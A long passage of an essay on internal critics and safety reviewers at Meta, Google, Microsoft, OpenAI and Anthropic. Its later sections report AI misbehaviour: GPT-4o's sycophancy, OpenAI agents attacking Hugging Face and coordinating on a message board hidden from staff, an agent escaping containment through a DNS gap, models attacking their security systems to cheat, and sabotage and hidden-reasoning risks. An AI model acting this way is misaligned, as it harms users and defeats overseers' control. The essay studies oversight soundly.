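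Meta also lost cases before the Oakland trial. A Los Angeles jury found that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, and Meta appealed the verdict in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In early August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people, according to Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

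On 26 August, eight days into the Oakland trial, Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years to nearly all the states and several territories. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) note in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the terms, which still needed a court's approval. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day, a block at night and hidden like counts. Instagram staff had tested hiding like counts years earlier, in a project examined in the case study *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023).

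It is hard to say how much of this Meta agreed to because of its own research. News From The States quoted the attorney general of Washington, D.C., as saying that the research had confirmed the harm, and Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, had testified that Meta put profit before safety. But Meta had told the court that penalties could theoretically reach $1.4 trillion, and even a small chance of that gives a company reason to settle, regardless of what its researchers wrote.

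### Product changes and documents

Meta's complaint about selective reading is partly fair. Integrity staff wrote about problems because that was their job, and Haugen chose which documents to copy. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to how Merrill and Oremus presented the emoji story, which could also be read as engineers making a guess, studying the results and correcting it. Rosen, in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021), argues that the emergency measures people wanted to keep were only a small part of Facebook's election work, and points to bans on more than 890 militarised movements.

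In Meta's defence, Clegg (2023) writes in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that experiments by outside academics and company researchers during the 2020 election add to research finding little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Those results weaken the broadest accusations against the feed. They don't contradict the integrity teams' narrower finding that some weights spread more misinformation, because a person can see more false posts without changing political views. Selective reading also doesn't explain Stepanov's record of the condition Zuckerberg set. Meta holds the complete test results and could publish them if they support a different conclusion.

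The ranking changes are the only results here with a measured effect on what users saw, but they were fairly small, and integrity staff had little control over how long they lasted. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by Election Law Blog, Facebook began favouring political posts that users considered worth their time, but in late 2021 Zuckerberg and the board, tired of accusations of bias, pushed to mute recommendations of political content altogether.

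The documents probably changed more, because they helped start an investigation that ended in limits on teenagers' use that Meta had not adopted on its own. Nobody can yet measure whether teenagers are better off. Most of the credit belongs to researchers who studied young users, though their work needed a leak, subpoenas and five years to have this effect. The people who fought over reshares and angry-face reactions have won nothing comparable in court, and none of the settlement's published terms deals with political misinformation.

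Other companies may decide to write less down. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, in which business groups opposed Williams's ruling, cites an article for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that documents unsealed in October 2026 describe Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study teenagers' health. The settlement partly addresses this problem by requiring an independent auditor who has extensive access to information and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Facebook's integrity staff had no such right, and Haugen had to break the company's confidentiality to get their work to anyone who could compel a change.

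## Responsible-AI teams at Google and Microsoft

Google's Ethical AI team invented tools that much of the industry now uses, yet the company parted with both of the team's leaders within three months. Microsoft closed a team that worked alongside product designers but kept another, with overlapping aims, that reviews risky uses of AI before release.

### Google's Ethical AI team

Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, founded Google's Ethical AI team in 2017, and Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader the following year. Gebru was already known for showing, with Joy Buolamwini of MIT, that commercial programs for identifying a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. The team studied how AI could harm people, helped Google's engineers avoid it, and published much of its research.

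Two of its methods spread well beyond Google. One was the model card, which the Munich ethicists later used for their skin-lesion software. Mitchell, Gebru and their colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 and recommended that developers report a model's accuracy separately for different groups of people. A card for Ruth's program would show whether it made more mistakes about applicants from certain neighbourhoods, which a single accuracy figure for all applicants would hide.

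The other was a procedure for a company to audit its own systems before launch, which Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, published in 2020. The auditors establish what the system is for and which of the company's principles apply, find out who built it and whom it will affect, collect the documents, run tests, and then weigh the risks. Each company still had to decide whether to hold a launch until the auditors reported their findings.

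*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI. Studies from before 2023 often found that companies kept no model cards or similar documents, while more recent ones describe wider use of them. Regulators are partly responsible for this change. Microsoft, for instance, published a model card for one of its image generators under a European code of practice.

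### The paper on language models

In the autumn of 2020, Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and one of her students. The paper was about large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of writing and which Google already used in its search engine. It warned that training them took a lot of energy, that nobody could check so much text for prejudice, and that readers would mistake fluent writing for understanding.

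Google approved the paper internally in October. In November, managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions. She also wrote to an e-mail list for women in Google's AI research division and their supporters, telling them their work on diversity was achieving nothing. On 2 December, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she hadn't resigned and that Google fired her.

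Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an e-mail to staff. He wrote that the authors had asked for approval a day before their deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Some of Gebru's colleagues replied that reviewers often approved papers at short notice and normally looked for company secrets rather than omitted research.

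Dean may have been right about the missing references, but authors can usually add them. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021. Google had a legitimate interest in the accuracy of research published under its name, and Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving. But neither side disputes that managers had the final say over whether the company's internal critics could publish as Google employees.

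That December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced a further review for "sensitive topics" earlier in the year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before writing about subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race or gender. In some cases, managers had asked authors to make their papers sound more positive.

Mitchell used a script to search her e-mail for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems.

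By then well over a thousand Google employees had signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had apologised for the doubts it had raised among staff. Google put Marian Croak, a vice president, in charge of its responsible-AI research, and in May she announced a plan to double the staff to 200. The company also promised a new procedure for sensitive departures and a questionnaire to show researchers early whether a paper needed extra review. Managers said most papers would not need it.

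The questionnaire could help researchers learn of a manager's objections earlier, but it gave nobody the right to publish despite them. A larger staff doesn't give researchers that right either. Nothing suggests that Gebru or Mitchell had come to share the company's view of its products. Gebru had worked at Google for a little over two years and Mitchell for about four. Samy Bengio, the research manager Gebru had reported to, resigned in April 2021, and that December Gebru founded an independent research institute.

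### Two models at Microsoft

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, according to 80 Level's *Microsoft has reportedly laid off the entire ethical AI team*. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. Microsoft moved most of the others to different jobs, and John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, assured the remaining members that the team was "evolving". On 6 March 2023, they reportedly learned in a Zoom meeting that the team was closing.

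The closure was part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees. Current and former staff told Platformer that Microsoft no longer had anyone dedicated to connecting its AI principles with the design of its products (*Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*).

Microsoft disagreed. Its statement, quoted in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023), praised the team's "trailblazing work" and said that product teams now had their own people responsible for applying the principles. Facebook had described the break-up of its Civic Integrity team similarly. Placing skeptics in product teams can involve them in decisions earlier, but they may then report to the manager whose launch date is at stake.

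The team's best-known warning was a memo saying that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could exploit artists' work and damage their livelihoods. According to Gizmodo, the team proposed safeguards that included blocking certain names from users' requests, and former employees said that Microsoft partly ignored the memo. *Microsoft eliminates its ethics and society unit* reports that the company launched the tool without the proposed safeguards. Microsoft said that it had changed the tool in response.

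The former employees had recently lost their jobs or their team, and Microsoft had a launch to defend. The company could settle the matter by publishing the memo with a list of the changes. The generator now runs on a newer model of Microsoft's own. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists explicit violence, nudity and harm to children as the main risks that the model's developers identified, but not harm to artists' livelihoods.

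The Office of Responsible AI, which survived, writes the company's AI rules and reviews "sensitive uses". According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, any team whose product might qualify has to notify the office and complete additional steps. A use is sensitive if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Ruth's program would qualify on the first ground, because it helps decide who gets a home. Her engineers would have to report it even if they had noticed no ethical problem, a requirement that an on-call ethics consultant could not impose.

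Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 of these cases since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI that acts with some autonomy, such as programs that operate a computer for the user. Nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and the life sciences. Microsoft also conducted nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that fit the level of risk.

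The results of the reviews are much harder to find. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that Microsoft claimed it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. In its 2026 account of the sensitive-use programme, Microsoft gives the number of submissions but not how many it approved, changed or refused. It also doesn't say how many people review them, so readers can't work out how much attention each one gets.

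Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret. If Microsoft refused only 1% of submissions, reviewers might be approving them too readily, or product teams might have learned not to submit bad ideas. A count of substantial changes, with a few before-and-after examples of products, would be more useful. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* already uses case studies to describe its process, so it could include the disagreements too.

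Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI probably survived partly because other people's work depends on it. Product teams lost advice when Ethics and Society closed but could still launch, whereas closing the Office would mean somebody else had to take over a compulsory step in the release process. The Office's sensitive-use reviews also help Microsoft identify products that fall under new laws on "high-risk" AI, which gives the company a legal reason to keep them. However, this comparison covers only two teams, and they differed in many other ways.

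Reviewers with formal power also answer to senior executives. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council that oversees the responsible-AI programme. Their seniority should make product teams take the rules seriously. But Scott is also executive vice president of AI, so he has a large stake in the technology under review. Below the council, "responsible AI champions" work within the product groups, which keeps part of the disbanded team's approach.

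### A literature made of interviews

Google and Microsoft might be unusual, so it helps to compare them with other companies. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two ran controlled experiments, so the studies provide much better evidence about what staff experience than about how staff affect products.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they might be inclined to think well of both the industry's efforts and the interview method. Even so, more than 120 of the studies they reviewed report that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development.

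The review also describes progress. In studies from before 2023, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness, and some had found bias only by accident. More recent participants often describe established tests and specialised jobs. This mostly compares different people at different companies, so the later studies may have recruited better-informed participants. One researcher, Vaast, avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously, which is good evidence of a change in attitudes but not in products.

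*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers were at Stanford, except for Andrew Smart of Google Research, who had helped write Google's audit procedure. Colleagues usually welcomed the ethics staff in principle, and one interviewee recalled people saying, "I'm happy to participate." But the staff ran into difficulty when a recommendation would take time or delay a launch, because few of them had the authority to insist on it.

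Some product staff may not know that responsible-AI teams exist. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team at their own company. A director at another firm told them he had never needed the fairness team because his company was "well-managed" and problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racially biased algorithms. Ten acquaintances are far too few to estimate how many product staff know about these teams, but the director's answer shows why waiting for product teams to ask for help can fail.

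*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 product managers and a survey of 303 people in similar jobs. The managers regarded themselves as upholding standards set by their leaders, not as exercising independent ethical judgment, whereas ethics staff tend to think that product managers make the decisions. The managers could review a product with their own team or protect users' data without special permission, but they needed support from above for audits and delayed launches.

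Even if a skeptic wins over the product manager, the manager may therefore be unable to act alone. Smith and colleagues report that committed leaders and company principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely. They used logistic regression, which normally compares odds rather than percentages. If 10% of managers without such support carry out audits, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 14 gives 14 to 9, or about 61%, which is about six times the original percentage.

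That would still be a very large difference, but leadership may not have caused all of it. A company with a big legal department might have both stronger principles and more audits. The same respondents reported on both their leaders and their own practices, and those who are proud of their employer may have answered both questions generously. Still, the result is consistent with what the ethics staff say about the importance of support from senior leaders.

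### Influence without authority

Most responsible-AI staff begin by looking for allies. Dave, a pseudonymous interviewee of Ali and colleagues, tried to learn who had the most influence on a product team and made sure they were in the room when he presented his results. Other ethics staff focused on sympathetic teams and sometimes gave up on the rest, which saves time but directs help to the engineers who probably need it least.

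Alliances are also easy to lose because technology companies reorganise often. One doctoral student had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out which projects his team had already tried. If Ruth's influence depends on one friendly product manager, she may have to start again when that manager moves to another team.

Another common tactic is to present an ethical problem as a defect in the product. An interviewee called Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Ruth could use this tactic with her training data, since predicting rent payments should help landlords more than copying their old decisions would. But the tactic doesn't help when the right solution is not to use AI at all, a situation several of Ali and colleagues' participants mentioned.

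Problems that threaten neither compliance nor product quality rarely get priority, a pattern Ahlawat and colleagues call "minimum viable ethics". Crises can also win support, because a team that responds well to bad publicity can show why it deserves more money. But staff who rely on crises for support will spend much of their time on harm that has already happened.

Legal risk often persuades leaders who are unmoved by ethics. Deng and colleagues find that this argument works especially well in companies that already have compliance departments, and that laws not yet in force can also help. But teams that rely on it may end up doing only what the law requires or might soon require. Some studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found companies that formally required fairness tests but did not provide qualified people to run them. Meta's researchers also learned that a legal department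 worried about liability may prefer to have less evidence.

A skeptic can also argue that responsible AI is profitable because it keeps customers' trust or wins contracts from buyers who demand explanations, but someone will ask for the figures. The student with three bosses worked at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to prove that it would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw strong enough evidence. Deng and colleagues add that companies persuaded by profit may adopt ethical practices only when doing so is profitable, or use them mainly for publicity.

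Some teams try to depend less on persuasion by building fairness measurements into software that engineers already use. Engineers then see fairness results next to business results whenever they test a change. This can reach far more products than a small team could work on directly. But one person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another."

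Engineers may also misuse the tools. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data. Participants in another study ran every available fairness measure without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. Ruth's engineers could make the first mistake by deleting applicants' ethnicity but keeping their postcodes, from which the program could often infer it. Avoiding such mistakes takes someone with the right training, and the automated tool was supposed to reduce the need for such people.

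The most lasting gain is a compulsory review. One participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study described "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to complete an optional process, which the company's leaders later made mandatory. Ali and colleagues' interviewees mostly liked such reviews, though few of their companies had them. They thought a checklist could bring a risky product to an expert's attention, though it wouldn't fix the product by itself. Without enough experts to support it, the checklist can become a formality.

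### Personal risk, understaffing and burnout

Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited Gebru, a Black woman, as evidence that this work is risky for people from marginalised groups. One interviewee, Sam, said, "Being very loud about putting more brakes on it was a risky thing." Ayesha, a woman of colour, felt she had to speak up whenever she thought something terrible was happening, and to stay diplomatic when colleagues responded with hostility.

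The study is better evidence that people feared punishment than that they were punished, since it doesn't count how many lost a promotion or a job after objecting. It is also unclear how typical the participants were. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Four participants refused to be recorded. The most frightened people may have stayed away, while people with a grievance may have been especially keen to talk.

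Deng and colleagues also cite studies that describe responsible-AI teams as severely understaffed, with particular shortages of designers, policy specialists and people who work with users. Managers often assign engineers and data scientists to model building first. Ethics staff then have to fit their tests into a schedule somebody else has set, and may have time for only a superficial check. Start-ups have even fewer resources to spare, since many are struggling to survive.

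According to the same studies, the shortage causes much of the burnout in the field. Staff take on duties outside their formal jobs to keep the work going, and some of their colleagues avoid responsible AI because other projects have better resources. At one company in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, a senior full-time ethics employee was laid off, and managers informally asked another participant to continue some of the work as a volunteer. Interviews like these can't show how common burnout is, or whether it is worse than among other technology workers with tight deadlines. A company could find out fairly cheaply by comparing sick leave, resignations and anonymous survey answers across its teams.

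Dave had started his previous employer's work on AI ethics and left because of the pressure. He expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch, and thought he might have to become a whistleblower without any protection. Microsoft says it has updated its whistleblower policy in the past year to cover concerns about AI. A policy like that might have addressed Dave's concern about protection, but it wouldn't have addressed his other complaint, that companies leave fairly junior people to tell a team to cancel its launch.

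## Internal testers and red teams at AI labs

If a lab decides in advance that a model must pass certain tests before launch, junior employees may not have to argue for cancelling the launch themselves. Internal red teams and other staff testers also look for problems that no such test covers, and how the lab responds to those is much less predictable. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, although some of its testers thought the model was behaving slightly oddly. It withdrew the update within days. Between July and September 2026 the company twice halted much of its most advanced training, both times after models had got out of the environments meant to contain them.

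### Between training and release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked a model update that spring. Staff ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding. Experienced model designers talked to the model at length, in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests mostly examined whether a malicious user could get harmful help from it. For the most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, OpenAI also used red teams of employees and outsiders. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and staff looked at how they rated and used it.

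Red teams imitate attackers and careless users, and they try to break the whole product rather than put a fixed list of questions to the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes this work at Microsoft. Its case studies include a security hole in a video-processing application, a language model that could help automate scams, gender bias in an image generator's pictures of secretaries and bosses, and a chatbot's replies to someone in distress. A traditional security team would have looked for the security hole but probably would not have tested for gender bias or checked how a chatbot responds to distress. Labs also have staff test whether their monitoring systems catch misbehaving models.

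In its account, Microsoft acknowledges that many people doubt whether red-teaming works. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed research and recent industry cases and concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private.

The value of red-teaming also depends on what the company does with the findings. Suppose Ruth tests the finished rental program and finds that mentioning a wheelchair lowers an applicant's score. If her role is advisory, she writes a report and the product manager decides what to do. If she can require a fix, the engineers have to correct the fault and let her retest the program, though a senior manager may still allow a launch in the meantime. If she can block the launch, the company can't release the program until she approves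 it. A company can also let a test result decide instead of a person, for example by ruling that the program may not launch if mentioning a wheelchair changes any score by more than one point.

In 2025, OpenAI called its safety tests for malicious use "blocking", meaning they could stop a release. Its tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress, and its "vibe checks" were advisory.

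For the most severe risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. Top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees management's decisions. Executives can therefore set aside a red team's finding, even though it can bind the engineers.

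### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April 2025 update added a new element to the score, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Suppose a user asks whether to spend their savings on a weak business idea. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the old measure and a flattering one 0.6, so training favours frankness. Users enjoy flattery, so on the measure based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the frank answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the two measures count equally, the averages are 0.65 and 0.75, and training favours flattery instead. OpenAI's early explanation was similar. It said that several changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

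The A/B test was badly suited to catching this because it, too, relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users who rewarded flattery during training would probably reward it again in the test. The automated test results also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process didn't yet include that work.

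Some of the people doing the vibe checks said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI considered holding back the update over these doubts, but launched it because the users who had tried it liked it.

The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, user feedback and other early signs had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger users' mental health but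 did not estimate how many people it had harmed.

OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. The admission is credible because it embarrasses the company, but it leaves out who made the decision, how many testers had doubts and how strongly they expressed them. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over the vibe checks. That is easier to see in hindsight, since OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and testers may have felt uneasy about some that turned out fine. As with the Israeli devil's advocate unit, judging this warning fairly would require seeing the other warnings. OpenAI could publish what its testers said about the earlier updates.

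The testers don't seem to have been captured. They were model designers steeped in OpenAI's own rules for how a model should behave, yet some of them noticed that something was wrong. But "slightly off" was too vague for an engineer to know what to fix or a manager to know how much damage to expect. The experiments on sincere dissent suggest that such unease is most useful as a reason to look for more information. OpenAI could have asked the testers to spend a few more days on the conversations that bothered them, which would have been far less disruptive than withdrawing the update.

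OpenAI promised to give testers' concerns more weight. Someone would have to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could block the launch even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B test looked good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The promise doesn't give testers a veto, since whoever approves the launch still decides whether a concern is serious enough. The most convincing evidence that it has changed anything would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because of a tester's objection, despite good metrics.

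### The rating of Astra and the August pause

By 2026 OpenAI's testers had a written rule to support them, at least for hacking. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached this level. OpenAI came to this conclusion on the night of 6 August, announced it the next day, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

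On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to preliminary evidence about Astra and to the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". A reader could easily conclude that Astra's rating had triggered the pause.

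Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, places the start of the two-week pause in late July, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident. The rating led to separate restrictions on Astra and probably helped keep the largest training run on hold until late August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI stopped or resumed |
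|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access; then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra | Stopped Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements |
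| 28 August | The new requirements were in place for the largest run | Resumed that run, but held back some smaller ones |
| 20 September | An agent in training reached the internet | Stopped that run, then all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models |
| 1 October | The second pause ended | Resumed training and evaluation |

OpenAI hasn't named the person who ordered the two-week pause. Under the framework, top management makes the final decision on safeguards. But under the process described in the August announcement, staff can pause an activity without waiting for an executive. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

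The new procedure reverses the burden of proof. In April 2025, testers who were unsure about GPT-4o were overruled, whereas now a team that is unsure about an alert has to stop the run. The Critical rating worked the same way, since OpenAI restricted Astra when it could not rule out the danger, without waiting to confirm it. At Facebook, by contrast, integrity staff had to prove that a lower weight for angry reactions was safe. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work, and each false alarm can interrupt an expensive run. Staff will probably stop runs freely only if nobody punishes them when a run turns out to have been harmless.

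The rating delayed Astra's release but did not prevent it. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, after Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra that month as its first Critical model and planned to restrict access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first (OpenAI, 2026).

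OpenAI had some evidence for its confidence. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which staff based on the Hugging Face incident, a model working on a very hard task could cheat by attacking the security systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the runs where it had instructions to develop attacks, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Astra still didn't refuse about one forbidden request in twelve in the first test. OpenAI had other layers of protection for such cases. Whether they were enough was a matter of judgment, which OpenAI made itself while wanting to sell Astra.

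Outsiders disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the nonprofit Fathom, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Forlini pointed out that nobody could judge the new safeguards properly while OpenAI withheld important details of the attack. OpenAI's staff had said at a security conference that the agents worked together for months before the attack and left one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know existed. The company had been monitoring only the work it considered riskiest. Its August announcement mentions no earlier warning from a red team, so the two-week pause better supports the claim that accidents change a company's conduct than the claim that internal skeptics do.

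### The September pause and safety cases

The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September, OpenAI was training an agent on a search task, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numeric ones, and sent queries to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch also failed.

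OpenAI stopped the run and later halted all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, according to its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This made red-teaming a condition for further training, a much stronger position than the vibe checks had in 2025. The company also said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

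According to the incident report, OpenAI's "safety case" had relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documents. It described full safety cases as a goal, because each new generation of models behaves in ways that are hard to predict.

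OpenAI set out the resulting procedure on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that monitoring now covers every internal use of a model with tools.

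The review before staff use is probably the most important of these changes for an embedded skeptic, since the testers of GPT-4o gave their opinion only just before public release. Safety cases should also make objections easier to state. A red-teamer may be unable to say whether a training run is dangerous overall, but can try to disprove the specific claim that the model cannot reach the internet. Someone still has to try in time. In September the claim was already written down, but the agent disproved it before anyone else did.

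### Anthropic's internal critics

The work of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team includes criticising the company's own reports on how dangerous its models are. One of its reviews appeared in October 2025 alongside a report on sabotage, which *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* summarises (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report considered whether Claude Opus 4, then already in public use, might act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by weakening safety research or tampering with its successors' training data. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

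Anthropic (2025) based this conclusion largely on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. For each claim, Anthropic also considered whether the model might have deceived its testers.

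Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the Stress-Testing team's review. The team saw the passages Anthropic removed from the public version of the report, and Anthropic asked the team to comment on whether removing them was appropriate. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman, the report's lead author, says the team checked the facts, analysed many of the results independently and wrote what was basically a critique.

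The reviewers agreed with the report's assessment of the risk but objected to some of its framing and doubted some of the supporting arguments and evidence. Over several rounds of revision, Bowman and colleagues substantially changed their account of how sabotage might happen. They didn't accept every criticism, and thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

The work also supported a change in how Anthropic trains its models. The report relied partly on Opus 4's inability to hide its reasoning, but it acknowledged that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in that reasoning. Anthropic moved away from this kind of training with the later models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely more on their written reasoning. Bowman and colleagues credit the changes to drafting the report as well as to both reviewers,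 the internal Stress-Testing team and the outside evaluator METR. The internal critics' own contribution therefore can't be separated from the rest.

This review also did not test how much power the reviewers had. Anthropic had already released Opus 4, and the report was practice for a requirement that would apply only to more capable models, so a hostile verdict would have been embarrassing but would not have stopped a launch. The conclusion was also fairly uncontroversial, so an independent reviewer would probably have reached the same verdict as a captured one. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, an outside commentary, found the conclusion unsurprising and valued the report mainly as a precedent.

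Anthropic's openness about disagreement is more encouraging. It published doubts about its own argument, and METR had received an unredacted draft of the internal review, so an outsider could have noticed if the published version was milder. The Stress-Testing team had also examined the evidence that Opus 4 fell below the level of autonomy at which Anthropic's policy requires stronger precautions. That assessment bore more directly on what the company was allowed to do, but Anthropic shared it with METR and left it out of the public report.

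The team reviewed another sabotage report in 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) again saw a draft of the team's review. The team's independence will be easier to judge when Anthropic needs a favourable report to release a model and the reviewers think the risk is too high.

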